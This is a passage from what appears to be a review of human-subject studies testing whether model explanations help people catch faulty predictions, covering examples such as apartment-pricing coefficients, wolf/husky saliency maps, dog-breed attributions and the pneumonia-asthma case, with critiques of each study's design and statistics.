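Without the note, people who saw the coefficients again made smaller corrections than people who did not, so the harm occurs even when people don't guess the model's price first. With the note, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one. Both results fit the idea that the formula draws people's attention away from the apartment.

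These results do not establish that overload is the reason, though. A note directing people's attention would help anyone who wasn't looking, whether because of too much information, too much trust or too little effort. The researchers did not track participants' eyes or ask them to think aloud. If overload were the only cause, people shown eight coefficients should also have been clearly worse at catching the errors than people shown two, but the number of features had no strong effect. As evidence of overload, the researchers cite the ordinary apartments, where the group with eight visible coefficients was the worst at simulation and made the least accurate estimates. But they found this pattern after the fact, and the largest difference in accuracy was about $16,000 on apartments worth $1.2 million on average.

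Another plausible explanation is that people accept a price such as the $1.5 million more readily when they can see how the model calculated it. The third experiment provides some evidence for this. The planned comparison, between two visible coefficients and eight hidden ones, found no significant difference in weight of advice. However, both groups with visible coefficients had a weight of 0.64, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 for the groups without them, and the overall effect of visibility was significant (p = 0.001). Seeing the formula may also lead people to put in less effort. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), machine-learning practitioners who had interpretability tools spent less time on their task and were less accurate.

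All of the apartment evidence also comes from lay people using linear models that made one kind of mistake, overpricing apartments with too many bathrooms. It can't establish how often people miss errors in general, let alone how they would deal with a wrong answer from a current language model.

### Readable models and overreliance

Following a model when it is wrong is called overreliance, but it is not always the person's fault. If nothing on the screen distinguishes a bad prediction from a good one, following a usually accurate model is reasonable. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) tried to allow for this by comparing decisions made with an interpretable model and with a black box, accounting for each person's prior beliefs, and measuring reliance against what would have been rational given the available information. Interpretable models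 could still lead to overreliance, and the amount varied even among models the researchers would have called equally interpretable.

*What do we even know about interpretability?*, by the same three researchers, presented one model in two forms that always give the same answer. One was a list of alternative conditions, such as "flag the case if A and B are true, or if A and C are true". The other was a score. In this example, A could be worth two points and B and C one point each, with a flag for any case that reaches three. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole numbers with fractions, people behaved much as they did with the list.

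Overload alone does not easily explain this result. Fractions make a score harder to read, so if overload were the problem, they should have made it worse. People may instead trust a neat score more than they should. Overload and misplaced trust could both matter in different settings, and researchers would detect neither by asking only whether people find a model easy to understand. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found a similar risk with written explanations in ordinary language, which led doctors and medical students to over-rely on a system for reading chest x-rays.

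Earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of human thought. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and they report situations in which explanations did reduce overreliance. If they are right, an explanation helps only when people have reason to use it for checking. Participants could have used the apartment formula to check the prediction, since multiplying three by $350,000 takes a few seconds, but nothing prompted them to do so.

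### Parole recommendations with a bias chart

Another approach is to tell people directly that a model has a fault. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 non-experts in the United States, split equally among African-American men, African-American women, white men and white women. Participants read profiles of offenders and decided whether to grant each one parole. Every participant made these decisions under three conditions, in varying order: without a recommendation, with a recommendation from the model, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias.

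The chart gave the size and direction of the bias and the contribution of each feature. Its measure of bias was

bias = PPV(majority) − PPV(minority)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "deny" recommendations that concern people who did reoffend. If 70% of a model's "deny" recommendations were right for white candidates but only 45% were right for African-American candidates, its bias would be 25 percentage points.

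No model produced the recommendations or the charts. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that exactly half were right, and generated the charts with random numbers, half of them showing high bias and half low. They adapted the profiles from real court records in Florida, copying each criminal history across both sexes and both ethnic groups so that neither sex nor ethnicity predicted reoffending. This design gave them close control, but it also meant that the recommendations and charts contained no information about who would reoffend.

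The main results concern accuracy gaps. For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between two groups of candidates. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
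| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by ethnicity, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, and the accuracy gaps between ethnic groups did shrink by a statistically significant amount when participants went from working alone to using the chart. But that conclusion is unsafe because the number of decisions differed too much between the conditions. A participant working alone judged only four candidates from each ethnic group, so one answer changed that group's accuracy by 25 points. With the chart, there were sixteen candidates per group, and one answer changed it by about 6. The gaps would therefore have shrunk even if the charts had no effect, and they shrank by about as much as expected from chance.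 The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the charts themselves reduced the gaps.

A second reported benefit is that participants' own decisions to deny parole became more accurate, with PPV rising from 45% alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. The 45% is hard to reconcile with an average accuracy of 60%. Half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who denies parole at least once and is right in more than half of all decisions must also be right in more than half of the denials. Participants who very rarely denied parole may have distorted the average PPV, which would again be most likely with only eight decisions.

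The charts did not clearly make people more sceptical. Participants agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without a chart and 56.6% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the system as less usable with the chart, at 65.2 out of 100 compared with 72.8 without it. The study could not have found an improvement in spotting individual errors, because charts showing high bias appeared just as often beside right recommendations as beside wrong ones. A chart that showed a real model's actual bias might do better or worse.

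### Showing workings and pointing to a fault

A coefficient shows how a model works, but the reader has to decide whether anything is wrong. With the three-bathroom apartment, the reader has to notice the odd layout, connect it with the $350,000 coefficient, see that the extra bathrooms have added $700,000, and conclude that no buyer would pay that much for them. The outlier note pointed out the odd layout. The bias chart went further and identified a model as unfair, although a model that is unfair overall can still be right about a particular candidate.

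Pointing to a fault works only if a person or another program can find it first. In the apartment experiment, the researchers knew which apartments to mark because they had invented them. They suggest that developers could train a second model to flag unusual inputs, but an unusual input does not always lead to a wrong output. The note appeared only on apartments that the model overpriced, so the experiment can't show how often such a note would lead people to override a correct price.

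Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, ask whether explanations really explain a decision or "merely advocate" for it. They suggest also showing people a conflicting prediction with its own explanation, which does not require knowing in advance which predictions are wrong. Someone pricing the apartment might see one argument for $1.5 million and another for $800,000, and would have a reason to look at the bathrooms. The drawback is that when the original prediction is right, people also see an argument for a wrong one.

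Visible coefficients did help the researchers, who could see from them that the apartment models would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to bring this out. They were looking for a weakness and could choose inputs that would expose it, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment at a time.

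## Noticing that a model relies on the wrong evidence

People could have caught the error in the three-bathroom apartment without an explanation, because the price was implausible. When a model reaches correct outputs through a spurious correlation, people can't see the fault in the outputs, and an explanation may be the only clue. Explanations should therefore be most likely to help people find faults in cases like this.

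### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that people notice when a model relies on the wrong cues comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

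The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which mark the patches of a picture that counted most toward the answer, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

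| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change, and the students also became much more certain. Before seeing the explanations, even those who mentioned snow had also speculated about other patterns.

However, the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students may have spotted the snow because they got another look, or because hearing the same question again suggested that their first answer was incomplete. *Two4Two* (2021) lists the work among several studies that show a method can work but do not compare it with a baseline. The classifier's two mistakes were also a strong hint that it was flawed. Seventeen students already distrusted it before they saw any explanation, and at least five of them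 had not mentioned snow. Since the students never saw a sound classifier, we can't tell how often explanations would have led them to raise a false alarm.

A larger experiment, reported in both *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) and *Sparks of Explainability*, filled some of these gaps. It again used wolves, huskies and a classifier that relied on the background. The 240 participants formed eight groups of 30. Six groups studied examples with different kinds of feature attribution, one saw no explanations, and one saw highlights that carried no information about the classifier. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers on new photographs without seeing any explanations.

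In the last of three rounds, people who had seen no explanations predicted 62.9% of the classifier's answers correctly, and those who had seen the uninformative highlights predicted 61.4%. The six attribution groups scored between 67.9% and 84.1%, so attributions seem to help people learn that a classifier relies on a conspicuous feature such as snow. The same methods brought no overall benefit in another test, which used a mixed set of photographs, half of which a much better classifier had got wrong. Its errors probably had more varied causes. Both tests measured only whether people could predict what the classifier did, not whether they objected to it.

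Ribeiro and colleagues also showed online workers explanations from their original newsgroup classifier and the version trained on cleaned posts, side by side, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers were good at picking the cleaned version with every kind of explanation tested, even though it scored lower on held-out posts. But people debugging a single model usually don't have a sounder one to compare it with.

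### Dog breeds on matching backgrounds

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge models one at a time, including a sound one. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported some experience with machine learning. Each participant played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs of four breeds at a time, each with the classifier's answer and an attribution map. They then used the five-point scale described earlier to rate whether the model was ready to sell, and gave a reason.

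Participants judged the sound model and four faulty cases. In the first, the researchers had trained the model on pictures in which each of ten breeds had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and bamboo for the Yorkshire terrier. In the second, they had assigned all the training labels at random. (The paper discusses this case under mislabelled examples, although its computer test of mislabelling changed only a tenth of the labels.) In the third, they had reset the final layer of a trained model. In the fourth, they gave a sound model breeds that it had not seen in training.

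The attribution maps came from three methods: Gradient, the simple pixel method described earlier; SmoothGrad, which averages Gradient maps over many slightly noisy copies of a picture; and integrated gradients. The table shows median ratings, with averages in brackets where the paper gives them.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
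| Matching backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

The last row contains an error. A median of 2 means that at least half of the ratings were 2 or higher, so the average must be at least 1.5, not 1.31. The medians for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients may have been swapped.

Participants firmly rejected the model with random labels, the one with the reset layer, and the one that faced unfamiliar breeds. Their stated reason was overwhelmingly that the predicted labels were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. These three cases therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations help.

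The test using pictures with the same backgrounds as in training is a better one, because this model presumably got most of them right. The paper's summary states that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions", which is a little harsher than the ratings justify. With gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the sound model to 2.35 for the faulty one, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. For every method, most participants explained their rating by saying that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Still, opinions varied widely, and some participants recommended the model anyway.

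Some of the doubt about the faulty model may have come from the odd pictures rather than the maps. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, object to a similar set of images, with dogs pasted onto bamboo forests, because such pictures look artificial and make people suspect the background.

Integrated gradients helped people least, and those who used it rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. Poor maps were not obviously the cause. In separate computer tests on a different model, the bird-and-dog classifier, Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps with an ideal map of the fault, which highlighted only the background. Integrated gradients came closest, with a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for gradient and 0.63 for SmoothGrad. Because the classifiers differed, these scores can only be loosely compared with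 people's ratings.

Dogs are also a familiar subject, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about. A layperson looking at knee x-rays, for instance, could not tell whether a grade was wrong.

### Warning people about spurious signals

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues again asked people to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment, in the study described earlier that warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The planted signals were the tag, the stripes and the blurred background. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training examples, scores from a method called TCAV, or, in the control condition, the model's predictions alone.

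TCAV measures how far a model's output depends on a concept that someone has chosen. Suppose the concept is a hospital tag. The user collects pictures with tags, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from other pictures by looking at the activity h inside the network. The coefficients of this classifier form a direction v, which roughly means "more tag". The method then computes

S = ∇f(h) · v

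Here f is the model's score for one class, and ∇f(h) gives how fast that score changes with each part of h. S is therefore how fast the score rises as the activity moves toward "more tag". If S is reliably positive for a class, the tag counts as evidence for that class.

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
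|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who had no warning did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the explanations, and that people who had a warning rejected it only with TCAV. Both conclusions hold if rejection means a median rating below the midpoint of 3, but they leave out how people rated the sound model. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median by one point for both the faulty model and the sound one. Because the gap between the two models stayed the same, the warning may have made these participants more cautious in general without making them better at finding the fault. The warning did not widen the gap for any of the three explanations, although medians in whole points are crude and could hide a modest improvement.

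The ratings from people who were not warned about spurious signals favour explanations more than the paper's conclusion suggests. People who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. This is some sign that they noticed the fault, but a typical rating of 3 means that the tester is undecided and may well let the model through. Influential examples did not help, since people gave both models a 3 whether or not they had been warned.

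### Suspected and unsuspected faults

Explanations seem to reveal faults in the wolf study but mostly not in the Adebayo studies. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the earlier successes involved signals that someone already knew about or suspected. An explanation can confirm such a suspicion if the signal is visible, but people who suspect nothing may never ask for the explanation that would show it.

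According to their paper, feature attributions reveal the model's reliance on the tag only if someone inspects an x-ray that contains the tag and asks for the explanation of the class that goes with it. If the x-ray has no tag, the map can't show one, and the person would have to notice some other oddity. With TCAV, someone has to think of testing for tags. The researchers found that the scores for ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ reliably between the sound and the faulty model, so testing those would not have revealed the fault.

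With influential examples, someone has to start from a tagged x-ray and notice that the highest-ranked training x-rays have tags too. People often judge these rankings by counting how many of the top examples belong to the same class as the starting x-ray. If the model relies on the tag, tagged x-rays will tend to rank highly, and because they all belong to one class, the ranking looks better. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this measure can therefore give people false confidence in a faulty model.

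A method called ACE discovers concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments and testing the segments as concepts, so people might not need to suspect a particular cue, such as a tag, beforehand. When the researchers tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Even someone who suspects the right cue needs an explanation that makes it visible. An attribution map shows where the important pixels are, so it can point to a tag, which has a definite place. Blur extends over the whole background, so a highlighted background could mean that the model relies on the blur, the colour or an object in the scene. The maps barely picked out the blur anyway, as the similarity scores in the earlier section showed. TCAV also did poorly on blur when the researchers tested for it directly. Blurred pictures did move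 toward the top of the rankings of training examples, but probably only someone already thinking about blur would notice what those pictures had in common.

The students in the wolf study had not been told about the snow, but 12 of the 27 suspected that the classifier relied on it before they saw an explanation. The snow was plainly visible, both wrong answers suggested that it mattered, and the researchers had asked how the classifier told the animals apart. For many of the students, LIME's explanations therefore confirmed a suspicion they already had.

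Sixt and colleagues made that kind of head start much harder to get. They drew two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are each made of eight blocks and differ in the position of their legs. They made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal, but too weakly for either to stand out. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly. Changing only the legs reversed its prediction in 41.7% of pictures, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape.

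The 240 participants in the main study judged which attributes mattered to the model. Some saw only 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by how certain the model was. Others saw automatically discovered concepts, or counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a picture that move the model toward the other answer. People did better with the sorted pictures than with the concepts. Counterfactuals worked about as well as the sorted pictures overall, although they helped with some attributes. The sorted pictures were not a strong baseline, since participants in a preliminary study of 50 people had struggled to find both biases with them. The task also supplied the attributes to consider, which a person inspecting an unfamiliar model would have to think of alone.

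### True but irrelevant detail

The explanations described so far have at worst left people undecided, but an explanation can also reassure them. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, studied displays whose contents were true but did not help anyone judge the model. They call this material trust junk, a term they take from earlier work on data visualisation.

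Their model predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States take to qualify. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Most candidates in the data did pass, so the model was still right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, but participants did not learn that.

The researchers recruited 83 people online, randomly assigned them to three displays, and asked each person to judge whether eight candidates would pass an exam. The basic display, which 28 people saw, gave the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Another 27 people also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of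 three similar candidates. Those profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the fact that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

People with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, versus 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They also followed it more often when it was wrong. Overreliance, which the paper expresses as a percentage of errors, was 89.3% with the full display and 75.3% with the others. The average trust score was 16.8 with the basic display, 20.1 with the accuracy statistics and 25.3 with the full display, but only the difference between the basic and full displays was statistically significant.

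The effect on judgements of fairness was less clear. On a seven-point scale, people with the basic display gave the model 3.9 for fairness across races, and both other groups gave it 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly on questions about gender bias, bias in general or ethics. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the basic display mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants gave even a partly correct account of what drove the predictions.

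Because the extra material came in bundles, the study can't show whether the charts, the profiles or the amount of information made the difference. It also had no fair model for comparison, so people might trust any model more when its display is detailed. None of the displays stated that race and gender decided the outcome, so we don't know whether people would have noticed an explanation that did among the other information. Even with the basic display, 16 of the 28 people did not mention race or gender. To find the fault, they had to compare predictions across candidates, but the display explained only one candidate at a time.

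### A bike-rental model with faults in plain view

The bar-exam displays hid the fault. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) instead told people that a model was imperfect, showed them its workings, and asked where it went wrong. They also tested whether a conversational assistant based on a language model would help.

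The model predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. It was an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, roughly like this:

rentals = b + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind speed) + f₃(hour) + …

Each f is a curve a person can look at. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced some implausible curves. One curve predicted more rentals in strong wind.

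The 42 participants had jobs that involved decisions in areas such as marketing or operations. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals each time. During practice, one group could ask the assistant questions, and the other could consult a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups then made predictions for new cases without help or feedback. Finally, they answered eight questions, each with six options, about where the model was badly wrong, for example in which range of wind speeds. The correct option was the range in which the model differed most from one trained on all the data.

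People who had used the assistant got 34% of these questions right, and people who had used the fixed list got 31%, compared with 17% for guessing. So participants learned something, but on average they found fewer than three of the eight faults, even though they had been shown the curves and knew the model made mistakes.

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the reported figures gives a 95% interval of about −7 to +13 percentage points, so the assistant could still have a useful benefit. The researchers doubt that a much larger sample would change the result, but the data are too limited to support that much confidence. Many participants also made little use of the help offered. The researchers call the study preliminary. It had no group without the curves, so it can't show how much the curves contributed. The language model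 only helped people read the curves, so the results do not show how well anyone would find faults in a language model.

Participants' own predictions were more accurate than the model's, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with 121. They could have done this using common sense about when people cycle. A person can correct the model's estimate for a windy day by lowering it, without knowing that the model's curve for wind speed is wrong.

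### From showing a fault to finding it

Advocates of using explanations to find faults often go directly from "the explanation shows the fault" to "people will find the fault". This step depends on several unstated assumptions. The full argument is as follows.

1. When an input contains the spurious signal, the explanation marks that signal.
2. People look at explanations of inputs that contain the signal.
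3. People who see the marked signal recognise that the model relies on it and should not. **This premise fails.**
4. People who recognise the fault report it or reject the model.

Therefore, people will find the fault and act on it.

Premise 1 is often true of visible signals such as tags, but much less often of blur, and it was not true of the bar-exam displays. Premise 2 is true in most experiments because the researchers choose the inputs. Outside an experiment, it is true only if someone finds the right inputs by luck or because they already suspect a problem. If only one hospital in fifty tags its x-rays, a tester who opens a handful at random will probably not see a tag.

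Premise 3 is the weak point because it can fail even when the first two hold. The testers of the dog-breed model looked at maps that should have highlighted the backgrounds, and many could not decide whether to reject the model. The participants in the bike study had every curve on the screen and missed most of the faults. The wolf study shows that people sometimes recognise a fault, but the argument holds only if they do so reliably.

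As with the apartment formula, readers have to judge whether anything is wrong. An odd-looking map is weak evidence of a fault, because the maps of sound models may often look odd too. When testers in the 2020 study judged the sound model, only 30% of those who saw gradient maps and 40% of those who saw SmoothGrad maps explained their judgment by saying the map had highlighted what they expected. Others may also have seen what they expected but chosen a different reason. The task is easier for people with a specific suspicion. If they wonder whether a model relies on hospital tags, they can compare x-rays with and without them.

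Premise 4 is not fully reliable either. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. In the wolf study, at least one student also trusted the classifier after identifying its fault. Three students still trusted it after seeing the explanations, but only two had failed to name snow or the background.

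## What domain experts and machine-learning practitioners add

Three separate kinds of knowledge help with finding faults, and few people have all three, so even experts may miss some. Many of the people who missed faults in these experiments knew little about the subject or about machine learning.

Knowing the subject helps people judge whether a pattern makes sense. A lung specialist, for example, knows which conditions make pneumonia dangerous. Knowing machine learning helps people guess where faults come from, such as missing values that someone replaced with an average. Understanding the explanation tool means knowing what its numbers and colours stand for. Doctors usually know the subject and engineers usually know machine learning, but either may misread the tool.

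### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate but readable rule-based model included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe this project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and repeat the exercise with a newer interpretable model, using the project's records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died.

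The rule looked suspicious even without medical training, one of the researchers recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). But the researchers could not explain it, so they asked doctors, who decided that it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

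The 2015 model adds up one curve for each feature, as the bike-rental model does, and also has some terms for pairs of features:

s = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

With 46 features and ten pairs, the model has 56 terms. A person can find the asthma fault in it as follows.

1. Look at the graph for asthma. The researchers shifted every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, which means that values below zero lower the risk. The value for patients with asthma is below zero. Reading this correctly takes knowledge of the tool.
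2. Work out what the value means for a patient. Suppose that asthma lowers s by 0.3. A patient with s = −2.2 has a risk of about 10%, and a patient who differs only in having asthma has s = −2.5 and a risk of about 7.6%.
3. Ask why asthma would lower the risk. This takes medical knowledge, because the graph contains nothing about intensive care.
4. Compare the reason with the decision that the model will support. If the model helps decide who goes to hospital, it must not count the benefits of hospital care as a reason to stay at home.

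The last step matters because the same term can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it is used to decide on treatment. An insurer can reasonably want to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive. Even a doctor who is an expert on asthma could not judge whether the term is a fault without knowing what the model is for.

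The team in the 1990s assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to remove it. They decided against using the networks on patients because they could not see what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive intensive treatment and therefore appear to be at low risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, a linear model whose asthma coefficient anyone could change.

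However, the original project's members missed two other problems despite having readable models and medical advice, even though they already knew about asthma and could have looked for similar cases. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more intensive care, but say that someone would have to investigate before removing the terms.

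Explaining other oddities in the model requires knowing how the records were made. The graph for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Someone who didn't know this could conclude that heart rate makes no difference there. The record contained a zero for 91% of patients, apparently because hospitals entered normal rates that way. The predicted risk also jumps at around age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an accident of having few patients that old. Expertise alone does not show which explanation is right, so Caruana and colleagues suggest training the model on another sample to see whether the jump persists.

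The pneumonia work is a case study, not an experiment. It shows that people can find a serious fault by reading a model, but it didn't measure how many doctors would find the fault if given the 56 graphs without a hint. The researchers who read the graphs had invented the method that produced them, so they were unusually good at interpreting them.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Practitioners without such an advantage got much less out of similar graphs. Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), which predates the study by Kaur and Conrad. Each data scientist received data from the 1994 United States census, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two tools. Six worked with an interpretable model made of curves. Five worked with SHAP, a post hoc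 method that uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, and built those problems into the task.

| Problem | How the researchers included it | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
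| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

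Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. The average also overstates how much the tools helped, because an experienced data scientist can doubt a model from 1994, or a diagnosis based on 20 examples, without looking at any explanation. For the four problems in the data itself, the table shows 11 successes in 44 chances, or 25%.

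The altered ages produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Both tools displayed it correctly, and some participants took it for a real finding about income. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and reported complete confidence. But the agreement didn't show that the spike was real, because the test and the explanation both reflected the same altered ages.

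Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several trusted the tools because they were public and assumed that anything so widely used must work. One trusted the charts more because no other tool had shown the inside of a model that way. But two participants lost interest when the tool did not provide the kind of explanation they wanted.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This second group was less confident that the model was reasonable. However, they were not significantly more likely to mention a suspicion, and they gave the model similar ratings for deployment. Across both groups, 18.3% of participants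 gave it a low rating and 14.2% a neutral one, so about two-thirds considered it more or less ready.

The drop in confidence shows that participants took in some of what the charts contained. This qualifies a stronger claim. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the presence of an explanation can create trust even if its content is random. The paper is about the step-by-step reasoning that current language models write before an answer, and it advises against offering this reasoning to users as an explanation. The survey tested charts for a small classifier, so it can't show whether practitioners would be any more critical of that kind of reasoning.

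People often misread the charts. When the researchers asked what the score on the axis meant, 5.6% of people described it accurately for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand it at all, and often mistook it for the label in the data or the model's prediction. Users of the interpretable model answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than SHAP users did, and with less mental effort.

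More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience was weakly correlated with lower confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong. It accounts for only about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7% in confidence in the model, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. Individual cases varied widely. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, and another with four years found no red flags in the rearranged charts.

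Because everyone had a tool, neither part of the study can show whether the tools helped. Four of eleven people questioned the spike at 38, which could be a large improvement or no improvement over what people would do with a plain table of data.

### A classifier that looked for cactuses

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) report better results with image models. They asked 18 practitioners to take over a bird classifier that an intern had supposedly built and decide whether it was fit for use. All of them knew machine learning, but only some had experience with image models.

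The researchers had planted faults in the classifier through their choice of training pictures. Every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and no other bird did, so the classifier failed on woodpeckers without one. All the pine grosbeaks were red males, so it mistook the yellow females for another species. Other faults caused no errors in the test. For example, the classifier recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, and their test pictures also had water.

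Participants explored the classifier for an hour using several kinds of explanation. They could see which species it confused, look at attribution maps for individual pictures, and read lists of named features, such as "cactus", and how often the classifier used each one. Online workers had named the features by describing the highlighted parts of pictures. A separate page described what a bird expert would look for in each species.

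Two-thirds of the practitioners were successful, and the average score was 3.5 faults. A fault counted fully only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction. Many proposals were quite specific, such as treating male and female pine grosbeaks as separate classes. These results are more encouraging than the income study's, but the score includes faults that people found with help, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with participants after letting them explore on their own. The researchers' charts also exclude three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults, and the average may exclude them too.

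The practitioners were much worse at finding faults behind correct outputs. They usually started from species that the classifier often got wrong, and did not think to check its correct answers for irrelevant evidence unless someone prompted them. Some noticed the water by accident while investigating another error. Others opened the model's full list of features and saw that "water" and "branch" did not belong there.

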